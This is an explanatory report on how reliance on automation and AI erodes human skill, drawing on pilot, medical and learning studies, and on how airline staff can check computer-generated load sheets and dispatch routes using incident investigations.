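Long experience does not seem to protect the skills of people who have stopped practising. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator by hand with one engine shut down. All had just passed a licence check, but examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable and notably weaker than the rest.

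The pilots' total flying hours were not significantly related to how well they flew. Those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier airspeed. The correlation was 0.44 after Ebbatson allowed for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about 19% of the variation in steadiness.

Ebbatson tested more than 70 measures of flying and found that recent practice was related to 12 of them, when chance alone would produce about four. The airspeed result was the least likely to be due to chance. But pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so the study can't show how much the practice helped.

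*Flying the Needles*, a study comparing short-haul and long-haul crews, supports Ebbatson's conclusion. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely by hand. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school.

These studies used finer measures than Casner and colleagues, who found hand-flying skills largely intact, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only when a pilot was more than 300 feet off, and a pilot can become much less steady without drifting that far. Whether a skill has faded enough to matter therefore depends on how much precision the job requires.

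People are also unreliable judges of how much skill they have left. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they were still highly skilled. In Ebbatson's study, by contrast, 77% of pilots thought automation had made their manual flying worse. A manager who wants to know whether planners can still prepare a manual load sheet should have them prepare one, because their own assessment may be wrong.

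### Flight planning with and without software

*Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), an Iowa State University thesis, is the closest test of a planning skill. Volz taught 59 students to calculate headings, ground speeds, flight times and fuel use on an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use. Each student had to get a practice test completely right before starting five sessions, held every two weeks over nine weeks. Forty-six students completed all five.

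Everyone used the slide rule in the first session and scored about 75% on average. One group then kept using it, another alternated between the slide rule and a tablet program that did the calculation, and a third group used only the tablet. Everyone used the slide rule again in the last session, in week 9.

| Group | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
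| Alternating | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
| Tablet until the last session | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 37% |

Between the first and last sessions, scores fell by 40 percentage points in the tablet group and by 20 in the slide-rule group. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the groups' final scores did not differ significantly. In the last session, the tablet group took about 10 minutes, compared with 7 for the slide-rule group, and found the work more demanding.

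Even the students who never used the tablet got worse, and almost all of their decline came in the first two weeks. Volz did not tell them which answers were wrong, so they could repeat the same mistake at every session. Practice seems to have stopped the decline without reversing it.

The experiment shows that using the tablet was a poor substitute for practising by hand. It does not show that the tablet itself damaged anyone's skill, because no group spent the eight weeks doing nothing, and such a group might have forgotten just as much.

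The students were also far more accurate with the tablet than they ever were without it. A company that made its planners calculate live flights by hand to preserve their skills could cause more errors than it prevented. Practising on past or invented flights would be safer.

### Checking a dispatcher's fuel figure

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), an FAA-funded study, tested professionals on work closer to a dispatcher's. It put 24 airline pilots through seven simulated scenarios. Eight of the pilots were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier.

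In one scenario, the researchers asked the pilots how they had decided that the dispatcher's fuel figure was enough. Most had used a rule of thumb, such as 6,000 pounds an hour for an Airbus A320. By that rule, an 80-minute flight burns about 8,000 pounds, so a pilot would question a plan that allowed only 5,000.

Two of the pilots who had been away longest could not fully remember their old rule and made a deliberately cautious estimate instead. Several others had not looked at the fuel, and tended to say they trusted dispatch.

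Across the scenarios, pilots' ability to collect information, combine it and make estimates seemed to fade more than their ability to predict, plan and communicate. They also tended to forget how the flight management and autopilot systems interact, but remembered local facts such as the terrain around Phoenix. Half the pilots had trouble setting up a holding pattern, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away.

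These results come from only eight pilots in each group and a mostly qualitative analysis, so they are more useful for deciding which skills to test than for estimating how fast those skills fade. The pilots had also stopped flying altogether, while a dispatcher who relies on software still sees routes and fuel figures every day. That exposure might preserve some knowledge that would fade during a long absence.

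### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Two well-known crashes often come up as examples of skill fade, but investigators found several causes for each.

In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had no training in hand-flying at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. This suggests that they had never learned the skill rather than lost it. The investigators also cited the sensor icing, poor coordination in the cockpit, and a stall warning that stopped when the measured speed became very low.

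In July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three people died. The pilot had unintentionally put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed, and the crew noticed too late that the aircraft was flying too slowly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had too little training in visual approaches, and that the airline's policy of using as much automation as possible gave its pilots few chances to fly by hand. It also cited poor monitoring of airspeed, fatigue, a late decision to abandon the landing, and complicated autothrottle behaviour that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training did not explain well enough.

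Lack of practice was therefore a plausible contributor to the Asiana crash, but no one can tell whether more hand-flying would have prevented it.

### Doctors after routine AI use

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how well doctors in four Polish centres found adenomas without the AI, before and after it became part of their routine.

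The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, a different mix of patients, and existing trends among the possible explanations. The study also covered only one country and two short periods.

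Even if the AI did cause the fall in the detection rate, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to a marker on the screen and searched less carefully when it was missing. The detection rate alone can't distinguish this from a loss of skill.

Other studies of colonoscopy have not found the same effect. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence as inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the results of a separate study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it is too uncertain to predict how much skill other professionals will lose.

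A loss of unaided skill must also be weighed against the software's benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises detection by 5 percentage points when it is on, which is 95% of procedures, and that lost skill lowers it by 6 points when the AI is off. Overall detection then rises by about 4.5 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 6). The result could differ for a load-planning system, because an outage might fall on a disrupted day, when mistakes do the most harm. The calculation also omits any decline in people's ability to catch the software's errors while it is running.

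### Learning with an assistant

The pilots and doctors in these studies had mostly learned their work before they relied on software. Experiments with AI assistants show how relying on it can affect people who are still learning.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group, whose version gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers, did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

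Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, but students can still copy a correct answer without learning from it. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so comparing them suggests that the harm came mostly from how the students used the AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among adults doing a realistic task. They asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them, then quizzed them. Developers who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The assistant did not make developers significantly faster. Some people who asked it for explanations still learned well, although they may have been more motivated to begin with. The quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later.

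These students and developers had finished the work without learning what people normally learn by doing it, which is different from forgetting something they once knew. Their good results during practice hid this gap in their knowledge.

### What this means for new planners and dispatchers

An experienced planner who has forgotten how to prepare a load sheet without software will usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, and may need only a refresher. A planner who has always used the software needs to learn the task from the start. Employers can tell the two apart by checking whether the planner ever passed a test without the software. Years of service don't show this if the planner had the software throughout.

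Consider a 60,000 kg aircraft in which someone moves a 600 kg container 10 metres towards the tail. The centre of gravity moves back by

600 × 10 ÷ 60,000 = 0.1 metres.

Someone who has done many such calculations would question a screen that showed a shift of one metre, or a shift towards the nose. A new planner who has only dragged containers around a screen may not know what shift to expect. Similarly, a new dispatcher may release hundreds of correct flight plans without learning roughly how much extra fuel a strong headwind requires.

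The pilots Volz interviewed before the experiment described this problem. They use software for exact figures but check them against their own rough estimates. They said beginners tend to trust the tablet completely and may not notice when a mistyped number produces an absurd result. The pilots thought people should learn to calculate by hand before using software, because this develops a sense of what looks wrong. The experiment did not test this opinion, but it fits the results with students and developers.

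The problem can take years to appear. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. An operations room may seem to manage well with its software because two senior planners catch the strange results. When those planners retire, the room may lose much of its ability to catch them.

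### The missing measurements in logistics

No one appears to have published measurements of how quickly load planners, dispatchers, truck route planners or maintenance controllers lose skill when software does their work. The general pattern probably applies to them, perhaps strongly, because their jobs consist almost entirely of the thinking skills that faded most in pilots. But the pilots' rates of skill loss don't carry over, because four months without flying is very different from four months of approving computer-generated routes.

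Most studies also test whether people can do the task without help. A reviewer needs a slightly different skill, which is recognising when the software has done it wrong. A planner who has forgotten how to complete a manual load sheet might still notice that the weight on the screen is too high for a half-empty aircraft, while another who completes the sheet perfectly in a test might never think to question the screen. Volz's experiment is the closest to flight planning, but Volz did not show the tablet group any wrong answers, so we don't know whether those students became worse at spotting them.

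## Checking a computer-generated load plan

A load sheet calculation starts with the *dry operating weight*, which covers the aircraft, its crew and its equipment. Adding passengers, bags, cargo and mail gives the *zero fuel weight*, and adding fuel gives the take-off weight.

Many of these figures are estimates. Airlines rarely weigh passengers, so the software counts men, women and children and uses a standard weight for each. The FAA's *Aircraft Weight and Balance Control* (2019) tells US operators to make sure such averages reflect how they actually load their aircraft.

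Staff confirm the counts shortly before departure. At Qantas, a loading supervisor reports the final baggage numbers, airport staff report that boarding has closed, and a load controller uses both reports to issue the final load sheet. The pilots enter the sheet's weight and balance figures into a tablet, which calculates the take-off speeds, engine thrust and trim, a setting of the horizontal tail that affects how hard the pilot has to pull to raise the nose.

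If the weight entered is too low, the calculated takeoff speeds and thrust will be too low. In December 2023, the pilots of a Boeing 737-400 freighter at East Midlands Airport used a weight about 10 tonnes below the real one. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *Boeing 737-4K5, G-JMCV* (2024), they began to raise the nose at a speed about 15 knots too low, and the tail struck the runway.

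The captain had checked and signed the correct load sheet, but the papers also included a sheet from an earlier flight, and both pilots took their figures from that one. Each did the calculation on a separate tablet to catch typing errors, but the results agreed because both had used the wrong sheet. A check therefore has to cover the weight entered in the tablet as well as the weight on the signed sheet.

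A headcount by the cabin crew can serve as an independent check, as can the flight plan and the loading team's report. Weighing the aircraft could be another. NBAA, the US business aviation association, describes an onboard system by the Texas company Avix Aero that is meant to do this.

### What load-planning tools do now

Newer tools automate most routine load planning. Lufthansa Systems' NetLine Load can process a flight automatically and alert a load controller only when something needs attention. The company says one controller can handle up to 100 flights in a six-hour shift, or one every 3.6 minutes. Pilots can approve the load sheet in an app.

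In December 2025, easyJet agreed to adopt a similar system. Aircraft IT's *Smart4Aviation to Deliver Weight and Balance and Load Planning Solution for easyJet* (2026) describes software that involves staff only when it finds a deviation, with the captain still giving final approval.

An AI feature in CHAMP Cargosystems' *Cargospot Weight & Balance* produces a complex load plan for a freighter in five seconds, accounting for balance, aircraft limits and the separation of dangerous goods. A loadmaster can then drag cargo to different positions. Transport Journal's *CMA CGM Air Cargo with AI-based load planning* (2025) reported that the French group's cargo airline had introduced the feature.

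AviationPros' *Lodige Industries launches Cargo Direct to improve efficiency in air cargo terminals* describes another tool, a terminal system that can use 3D scans to fit more cargo into each container, while workers scan items and confirm each step. In a survey of more than 120 industry professionals for IATA's *2026 Air Cargo Technology Trends* (2026), 70% were concerned about growing dependence on technology and the risk of outages. Adoption is uneven, and AFM's *Evionica launches free weight and balance software for airlines* notes that ground handlers at regional and seasonal airports often still use local tools or paper forms.

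The suppliers advertise speed and volume but don't give error rates in their product descriptions. A buyer also needs to know what triggers an alert. If the software alerts staff only when a plan exceeds a limit, a plan that is two tonnes wrong but within limits can reach the captain with no earlier human check, leaving the captain as the only person to review it.

### The 2020 flight from Birmingham

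The July 2020 crew who noticed a discrepancy and accepted it were flying a TUI Boeing 737-800 from Birmingham to Palma. According to the AAIB's *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), the take-off weight was 66,495 kg in the flight plan but 64,889 kg on the load sheet, a difference of 1,606 kg. The load sheet also listed 65 children, compared with the 29 expected in the flight plan.

The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had often changed their plans at short notice before the airline's Covid shutdown. After a brief discussion, the crew accepted the load sheet.

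The check-in system had recorded 38 women with the title "Miss" as children because its programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" a woman. It counted each woman as 35 kg instead of 69 kg, which should have made the total 38 × 34 = 1,292 kg too low. The AAIB puts the error at 1,244 kg and does not explain the 48 kg difference.

The crew's explanation fitted the numbers well. Swapping 36 women for 36 children would reduce the weight by 1,224 kg, about three-quarters of the gap. But the extra children and the low weight both came from the same fault, so their agreement was no evidence that either was right. Someone walking through the cabin could have found the error, because only 27 of the 65 passengers listed as children actually were.

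The error had very little effect on safety. The take-off speeds should have been one knot higher. The crew set the engine fans to 88.3% of their reference speed, and the same calculation with the correct weight gave 88.9%. However, the crew had allowed for a 5-knot tailwind and the air was calm, so 88.2% would have been enough for the actual weight and wind.

Staff had caught the same fault 11 days earlier, when a dispatcher and a systems manager noticed a woman listed as a child and then found two more cases. Teams began correcting bookings by hand, but they did not work at weekends. Programmers added an automatic fix on 17 July, but it could not correct the bookings of passengers who had already checked in. Online check-in for the Birmingham flight opened early on Monday 20 July, before anyone had corrected its bookings.

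The airline asked check-in staff at all its ground stations to look out for the fault. The AAIB mentions no warning to pilots, who would have had good reason to question a count of 65 children if they had known about the fault.

### A load sheet that was too heavy

Overstating the weight can upset the balance, although it may seem safe because it leads to higher speeds and more thrust. In May 2014, a Qantas Boeing 737 left Canberra for Perth with 87 primary-school children at the back of the cabin. *Loading issue involving a Boeing 737, VH-VZO* (2014), a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, found that staff had checked them all in as adults. The system therefore counted each child as 87 kg, although the standard weight for a child of up to 11 was 32 kg.

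The load sheet overstated the take-off weight by about 3.5 to 5 tonnes. Because it placed all the excess at the back, the calculated balance point was too far back and the trim was about one unit out. The aircraft felt nose-heavy and the captain had to pull hard to take off. It exceeded its take-off safety speed by about 25 knots and climbed slightly less steeply than it should have.

The staff had the information they needed to catch this. An email about the group gave its average age as 12, but the fields for the number of children were blank, so an agent assumed they were adults. Load control delayed the final load sheet to correct the baggage weight by 759 kg, but missed a much larger error. The children had also been counted as adults on their flight to Canberra four days earlier, and that crew had noticed no problem, so an uneventful flight is weak evidence that the load sheet was right.

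### Mistakes that automation might prevent

People also make loading errors that software could prevent. At Gatwick in September 2018, an Airbus A319 pilot was copying passenger numbers from a paper form into a tablet and entered the number of passengers in each section of the cabin in the boxes for men, women and children. This made the calculated weight 1,962 kg too low, according to the AAIB's *Airbus A319 OE-LQE* (2019).

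The crew noticed that the zero fuel weight was about two tonnes below the figure in the flight plan. They rechecked their work, found no obvious mistake and used the lower weight. When they later entered a last-minute change, the app switched to a screen that no longer showed the numbers of men, women and children. They discussed the difference again beside the runway and decided to apply full thrust if the take-off seemed wrong. That was a poor safeguard, because an earlier investigation had found that pilots can't reliably feel when an aircraft is accelerating too slowly.

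The same pilots were able to find the mistake, but they didn't find it until after takeoff, when they were cruising.

The airline planned to look into sending the data to the tablet automatically, which would remove this kind of copying error. Software can also reject incorrect inputs that a person might overlook. Aerossurance's *Overworked Yuletide Loading Error* describes a clerk who entered the same container number twice in an old manual system. The newer system would have reported an error.

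Automatic transfer would not have helped at Birmingham, where the software itself put women in the wrong category. It can also clash with manual corrections. At Heathrow in May 2019, the load system listed the same consignment of mail twice. A dispatcher removed one entry and an electronic message from the cargo company removed the other, so the aircraft took off 953 kg heavier than its load sheet showed, according to the AAIB.

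### Fifty-one missing passengers at Canberra

A recent investigation shows how an error can persist even when several people suspect it. On 1 December 2024, storms in Sydney forced a Qantas Boeing 737 with 172 passengers to divert to Canberra. Seventeen got off, leaving 155 on board. The ATSB's *Passenger loading event involving Boeing 737-838, VH-XZK* (2025) describes what happened as staff prepared the short flight to Sydney.

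An employee mistyped one digit and selected the smaller Boeing 717. The system then removed some passengers and put others on standby. The employee noticed the typing error almost at once and had it corrected, but didn't realise the system had not restored the passengers. The load sheet left out 51 people and understated the aircraft's weight by 4,291 kg.

An airport manager later learned about the standby passengers, tried and failed to restore them, and assumed that load control knew. The load controller had also noticed the drop in passenger numbers, and spent about 35 minutes with a more senior colleague trying to understand it. The colleague advised using the system's figure because airport staff had confirmed it, and the controller issued the load sheet despite having doubts. About a minute later, the colleague found the missing passengers.

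The warning never reached the pilots, although the aircraft stayed at the gate for about another 12 minutes. The captain didn't answer a phone call and had turned off the company radio frequency to concentrate on the take-off figures. A message sent through an agent at the aircraft door didn't reach them either. The aircraft took off with speeds 3 to 4 knots too low, but the pilots had left a margin by planning to use the full runway and not counting on the headwind.

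Qantas had a rule that should have helped. After a diversion, pilots were to compare the new zero fuel weight with the previous one, allowing 100 kg for each passenger who had left. The captain did not recall doing this calculation, but its result would have depended on where the passenger number came from:

| | Using the 17 who really left | Using the 68 implied by the load sheet |
|---|---|---|
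| Expected fall in weight | 1,700 kg | 6,800 kg |
| Fall shown on the load sheet | 5,725 kg | 5,725 kg |
| Difference | 4,025 kg too light | 1,075 kg too heavy |

The error is obvious with the real number, but with the load sheet's own number the aircraft appears somewhat heavier than expected, which a pilot might take as reassuring. The captain had seen people leaving, but nobody had given the pilots a separate count. Qantas now requires a headcount when there is a discrepancy in passenger numbers. It also instructs staff to ask air traffic control to stop the aircraft if they can't reach the crew.

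### Errors that a weight comparison misses

An aircraft can match the weight on its load sheet and still balance in the wrong place. In September 2024, an agent at Caen in France entered 15.5 instead of −15.5 for the index that describes where an ATR 72 balances before loading. *Incident to the ATR72-212A registered F-HBCM operated by Chalair Aviation* (2025), a report by the French accident investigator BEA, says the software then showed the balance point as too far back, so staff moved two passengers forward. The move put the actual balance point too far forward.

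A cabin crew member noticed that the 13 passengers were sitting in unusual places and told the senior cabin crew member, who replied that the pilots had approved the seating. Neither told the captain, who had checked the load sheet without noticing the missing minus sign. The aircraft stayed within its certified limits, but moving one more passenger from the back to the front would have taken it outside them. Every ATR in the airline's fleet had a negative index, so the software could have caught the mistake by rejecting positive values for that type.

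The pilot of a Boeing 737 also had trouble raising the nose at Malta in 2017. The AAIB (2018) found that a ground handler had assumed passengers were spread evenly through the cabin, when more were near the front. Comparing total weights would not have revealed either problem, so someone has to compare the seating plan with where passengers are sitting.

In January 2021, a cabin manager at Edinburgh caught an error on the loading form before handing it to the captain, according to AeroInside's *Easyjet A21N at Edinburgh and Bristol on Jan 3rd 2021*. The captain reported the error, and the airline's investigation eventually found the cause.

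The limits and aircraft data stored in the software can also be wrong. The ATSB's *Weight and balance system* describes a small Australian airline whose software held incorrect maximum weights. Such software can show an overweight aircraft as within limits, and the pilot has no reason to suspect an error unless they compare the stored limits with the flight manual. The CAA's *AMC1 CAT.POL.MAB.105(b) Mass and balance data and documentation* says that UK operators should verify the output of computerised systems at least every six months.

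Weight limits can also depend on the weather. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Cites Airspeed, Weight in Bering Air Accident*, reported that a small commuter aircraft in Alaska was nearly 1,000 pounds over its limit for icing conditions before it stalled and crashed in 2025, killing all ten people on board. ABC News' *Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in deadly crash* (2026) added that the operator had a history of overweight flights. That history suggests a lasting problem with how the company controlled weight, but it doesn't show that anyone relied too much on software.

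### A procedure for checking the load sheet

The following procedure would have flagged the errors at Birmingham, Gatwick and Canberra:

1. Before looking at the final load sheet, note the expected zero fuel weight and passenger count from another source. The flight plan will usually do. After a diversion, use the previous load sheet and a count of the people who got off.
2. Compare these figures with the final load sheet. Check the seating and hold positions separately, and make sure the tablet contains the weight from the signed sheet.
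3. If the weight gap is larger than a tolerance fixed in advance, find the items that caused it. Confirm them by counting people, looking in the hold or reading the original cargo documents.
4. Correct the load sheet and compare again. The remaining gap must be within the tolerance.
5. If nobody can find the cause, keep the aircraft at the gate and have someone else prepare a new load sheet from the original documents.

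Zero fuel weight is better than take-off weight for comparing the load sheet with the flight plan because late changes to the fuel can hide a loading error. If the crew adds 1,500 kg of fuel and the load sheet leaves out 1,500 kg of cargo, the take-off weight will still match the flight plan.

The third step matters most, because people under time pressure readily accept a plausible explanation. At Birmingham, "there are more children than expected" would not have resolved the discrepancy until somebody had counted the children. After the correction, the discrepancy would have been 362 kg. At Canberra, the corrected load sheet would have differed from the expected weight by only 266 kg.

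The fifth step can delay a flight, and the airline has to accept that in advance. The crew could instead calculate the take-off from the heavier of the two weights, which would protect against setting speeds and thrust too low, but they still wouldn't know why the weights differ, and the balance could still be wrong.

### How tight the tolerance should be

The airline in the Birmingham case already required a new load sheet when last-minute changes exceeded 500 kg. That is a reasonable starting tolerance for a Boeing 737, but a tight tolerance produces many false alarms because passengers miss flights and bags weigh more or less than expected.

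The table uses invented figures to show the trade-off. It assumes that ordinary gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 400 kg, and that 1 load sheet in 5,000 contains an error of 1,244 kg, the size of the error at Birmingham.

| Tolerance | False alarms per 1,000 flights | Chance of catching the error | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 211 | 97% | about 1,090 |
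| 1,000 kg | 12 | 73% | about 85 |
| 1,500 kg | 0.2 | 26% | about 3 |

If each false alarm takes ten minutes to trace, staff will spend about 180 hours on false alarms for every error they catch with the 500 kg tolerance, and 14 hours with the 1,000 kg tolerance. With the tighter limit, staff who have traced hundreds of harmless gaps will also expect the next one to be harmless. An error as large as the one at Canberra would almost certainly exceed any of these limits.

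A small gap can be the first sign of a fault that will cause a larger one, as happened when the number of women recorded wrongly rose from three to 38 in 11 days. A limit of 1,500 kg could miss such early signs, although it is defensible for a single Boeing 737 flight, since the Birmingham error changed the speeds by only one knot. Smaller aircraft also need tighter limits, since 500 kg is less than 1% of the Birmingham aircraft's take-off weight but nearly 3% of the Caen aircraft's.

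Airlines should replace the invented figures with a few months of their own records, separating normal days from disrupted ones. A more accurate weight forecast would reduce false alarms and allow a tighter tolerance. But if the forecast uses the same check-in data as the load sheet, the two may agree because they share an error.

An airline could also use two limits. Crews would stop and trace any gap above 1,000 kg, while the software would record smaller gaps for someone to review the next day. Under the same assumptions, the average gap over 100 flights would normally stay within about 80 kg of zero. If the system recorded three women as children on every flight, that error would shift the average by about 100 kg. A reviewer could notice the shift, even though no single crew would have reason to question a gap that small.

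## Judging a recommended route

A load planner who doubts a weight can have someone count the passengers, but a dispatcher can't check a doubtful route this way because the result depends on weather that hasn't happened yet. Even afterward, the result may not show whether the choice was careful, since careless choices usually work out and a storm can grow unexpectedly and spoil a careful one. The dispatcher has to judge the route on the current forecast and on what would happen if that forecast were wrong.

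### What the software proposes

Planning a route means checking winds, altitudes, storms and closed airspace. Kwon reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that about 100 dispatchers at Alaska Airlines used to look these up on separate websites. Each typically had about 20 flights to plan. In an eight-hour shift, that would leave 24 minutes per flight, minus the time they spent following flights already in the air.

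In 2021 the airline licensed Flyways, software from the start-up Airspace Intelligence. It gathers the information on one screen and alerts the dispatcher to possible improvements, such as a small route change that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. It also covers all the airline's flights together. Without it, two dispatchers could unknowingly plan two arrivals in Boston for the same moment, and the aircraft might have to circle.

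Skywise (2026) describes a newer planning tool that shows a route's fuel burn, distance, time, cost and payload capacity, and whether it complies with the rules. A route can look good on all these measures and still depend on a gap between two storms staying open. After a test with the cargo airline Kalitta Air on a flight from Brussels to Cincinnati, the company reported a productivity gain of up to 80%, but that figure doesn't measure whether dispatchers still caught the bad routes.

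Another supplier proposes that dispatchers look at fewer plans. Jeppesen's *Stop Letting Repetitive Work Drive Up Your Dispatch Labor Costs* recommends that software monitor conditions before departure and flag a flight only after a trigger, such as a sudden weather shift or a new route restriction. This would give dispatchers more time for the difficult flights. But some plans are fragile from the start, and software that flags only changes will miss them.

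### What an acceptance rate can show

Alaska Airlines tried the Flyways software for six months starting in mid-2020. According to Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*, the software found possible savings on 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights had one recommendation, dispatchers would have changed about 20% of all mainline flights (0.64 × 0.32).

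Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* gives a higher acceptance rate of about half, citing Pasha Saleh, an executive at the airline. Alaska Airlines later reported possible improvements on 55% of flights, and fuel savings of 3 to 5% on flights longer than four hours. No airline seems to have made its acceptance rates for 2025 or 2026 public.

An acceptance rate of one third doesn't by itself show that dispatchers are checking suggestions carefully. Suppose 90 of 100 suggestions are good and 10 are bad. One dispatcher accepts 32 good ones and rejects all the bad ones. Another picks at random and accepts about 29 good ones and 3 bad ones. Both accept 32% of the suggestions. A rise from a third to a half could mean that the software had improved or that dispatchers had stopped looking closely.

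Dispatchers had understandable reasons to refuse. Flyways may route an aircraft straight towards a dangerous-looking storm because it forecasts that the storm will have dissipated by the time the aircraft arrives (Fortune, 2021). Going round the storm instead could be good judgment or a wasted detour, and the airline can find out which only by recording what the storm did. Flyways already prompts dispatchers for a reason when they dismiss a suggestion, so the airline could compare those reasons with the weather that followed.

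Flyways also learns from dispatchers' past decisions, although its developers filter the data so that it doesn't simply imitate them. A dispatcher should therefore be only somewhat reassured when its route matches their own, since the software may have learned the same habits.

Saleh told Skift (2021) that dispatchers could do their job even if the recommendations stopped. That was believable because they had been planning without the software until the year before. It may not be true of dispatchers who joined later.

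### Thirty pilots and four storms

The most detailed experiment on this kind of decision dates from the early 1990s. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues gave 30 pilots from eight major airlines a computer tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 flying hours. They spent about half of a three-hour session learning the tool, then all worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud.

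All the pilots had maps of the current and forecast weather, and the computer worked out the fuel, time and altitudes for any route they drew. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- With *sketching only*, pilots had to draw every route themselves, one navigation point at a time.
- With *route on request*, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
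- With *route shown at once*, they had both of those tools, and the computer also displayed a route with no forecast turbulence or rain as soon as the case began.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice.

| Flight and choice | Sketching only | Route on request | Route shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to the Chicago area: took the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
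| Oakland to Joliet: took a slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: took the quicker northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### Where the computer helped

A line of thunderstorms blocked the Oakland flight's path. The detours to the north and south were nearly the same length, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own route went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, only one went south.

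Sketching caused similar trouble on other flights. On the Portland flight, two pilots left the original route later than they should have and used extra fuel. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route needed. Two others each took six attempts to settle on a route.

There are too many possible routes for a person to search by hand in a few minutes. An airline that took away the computer's suggestions to keep its dispatchers alert would use more time and fuel on ordinary days.

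### Where the computer's route was poor

The researchers chose the San Antonio case because the computer handled it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The computer treated the forecast as certain. When it searched for a route with no turbulence or rain, it produced one running east between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged and closed the gap.

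A better route ran to the west. The computer would find it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, but the pilots who were shown a route immediately saw the eastern one first.

One of the ten pilots who sketched their own route chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who saw one immediately. Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but a difference of three pilots is weak evidence for that claim. If five of the 20 pilots in the first and last groups would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used, dividing those 20 at random into two groups of ten would still produce a gap of three or more about 30% of the time.

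The 40% also comes from a single case that the researchers picked for its bad suggestion, so an airline can't use it to estimate how often its dispatchers accept poor routes. The pilots' recorded thoughts are more useful than the counts because they show how experienced people arrived at a bad choice.

### How experienced pilots talked themselves into it

Nine of the ten pilots who saw the eastern route at once still worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of those who could only sketch routes and three of those who could request one.

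Several of these pilots made the same mistake. They noted the computer's eastern route, then created a western one and checked it for turbulence. They found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, saw no other option, and went back to the eastern route. They had rejected the western route because of turbulence alone, without asking whether the storms beside the recommended route were a worse problem. A pilot in another group found the same turbulence on the western route and dealt with it by raising the altitude of that leg.

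The pilot who sketched the eastern route himself chose each leg by looking at the storms nearest to him at that navigation point, so he never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He told the researchers afterwards that the western route was clearly better. One of the pilots who had accepted the computer's eastern route said much the same.

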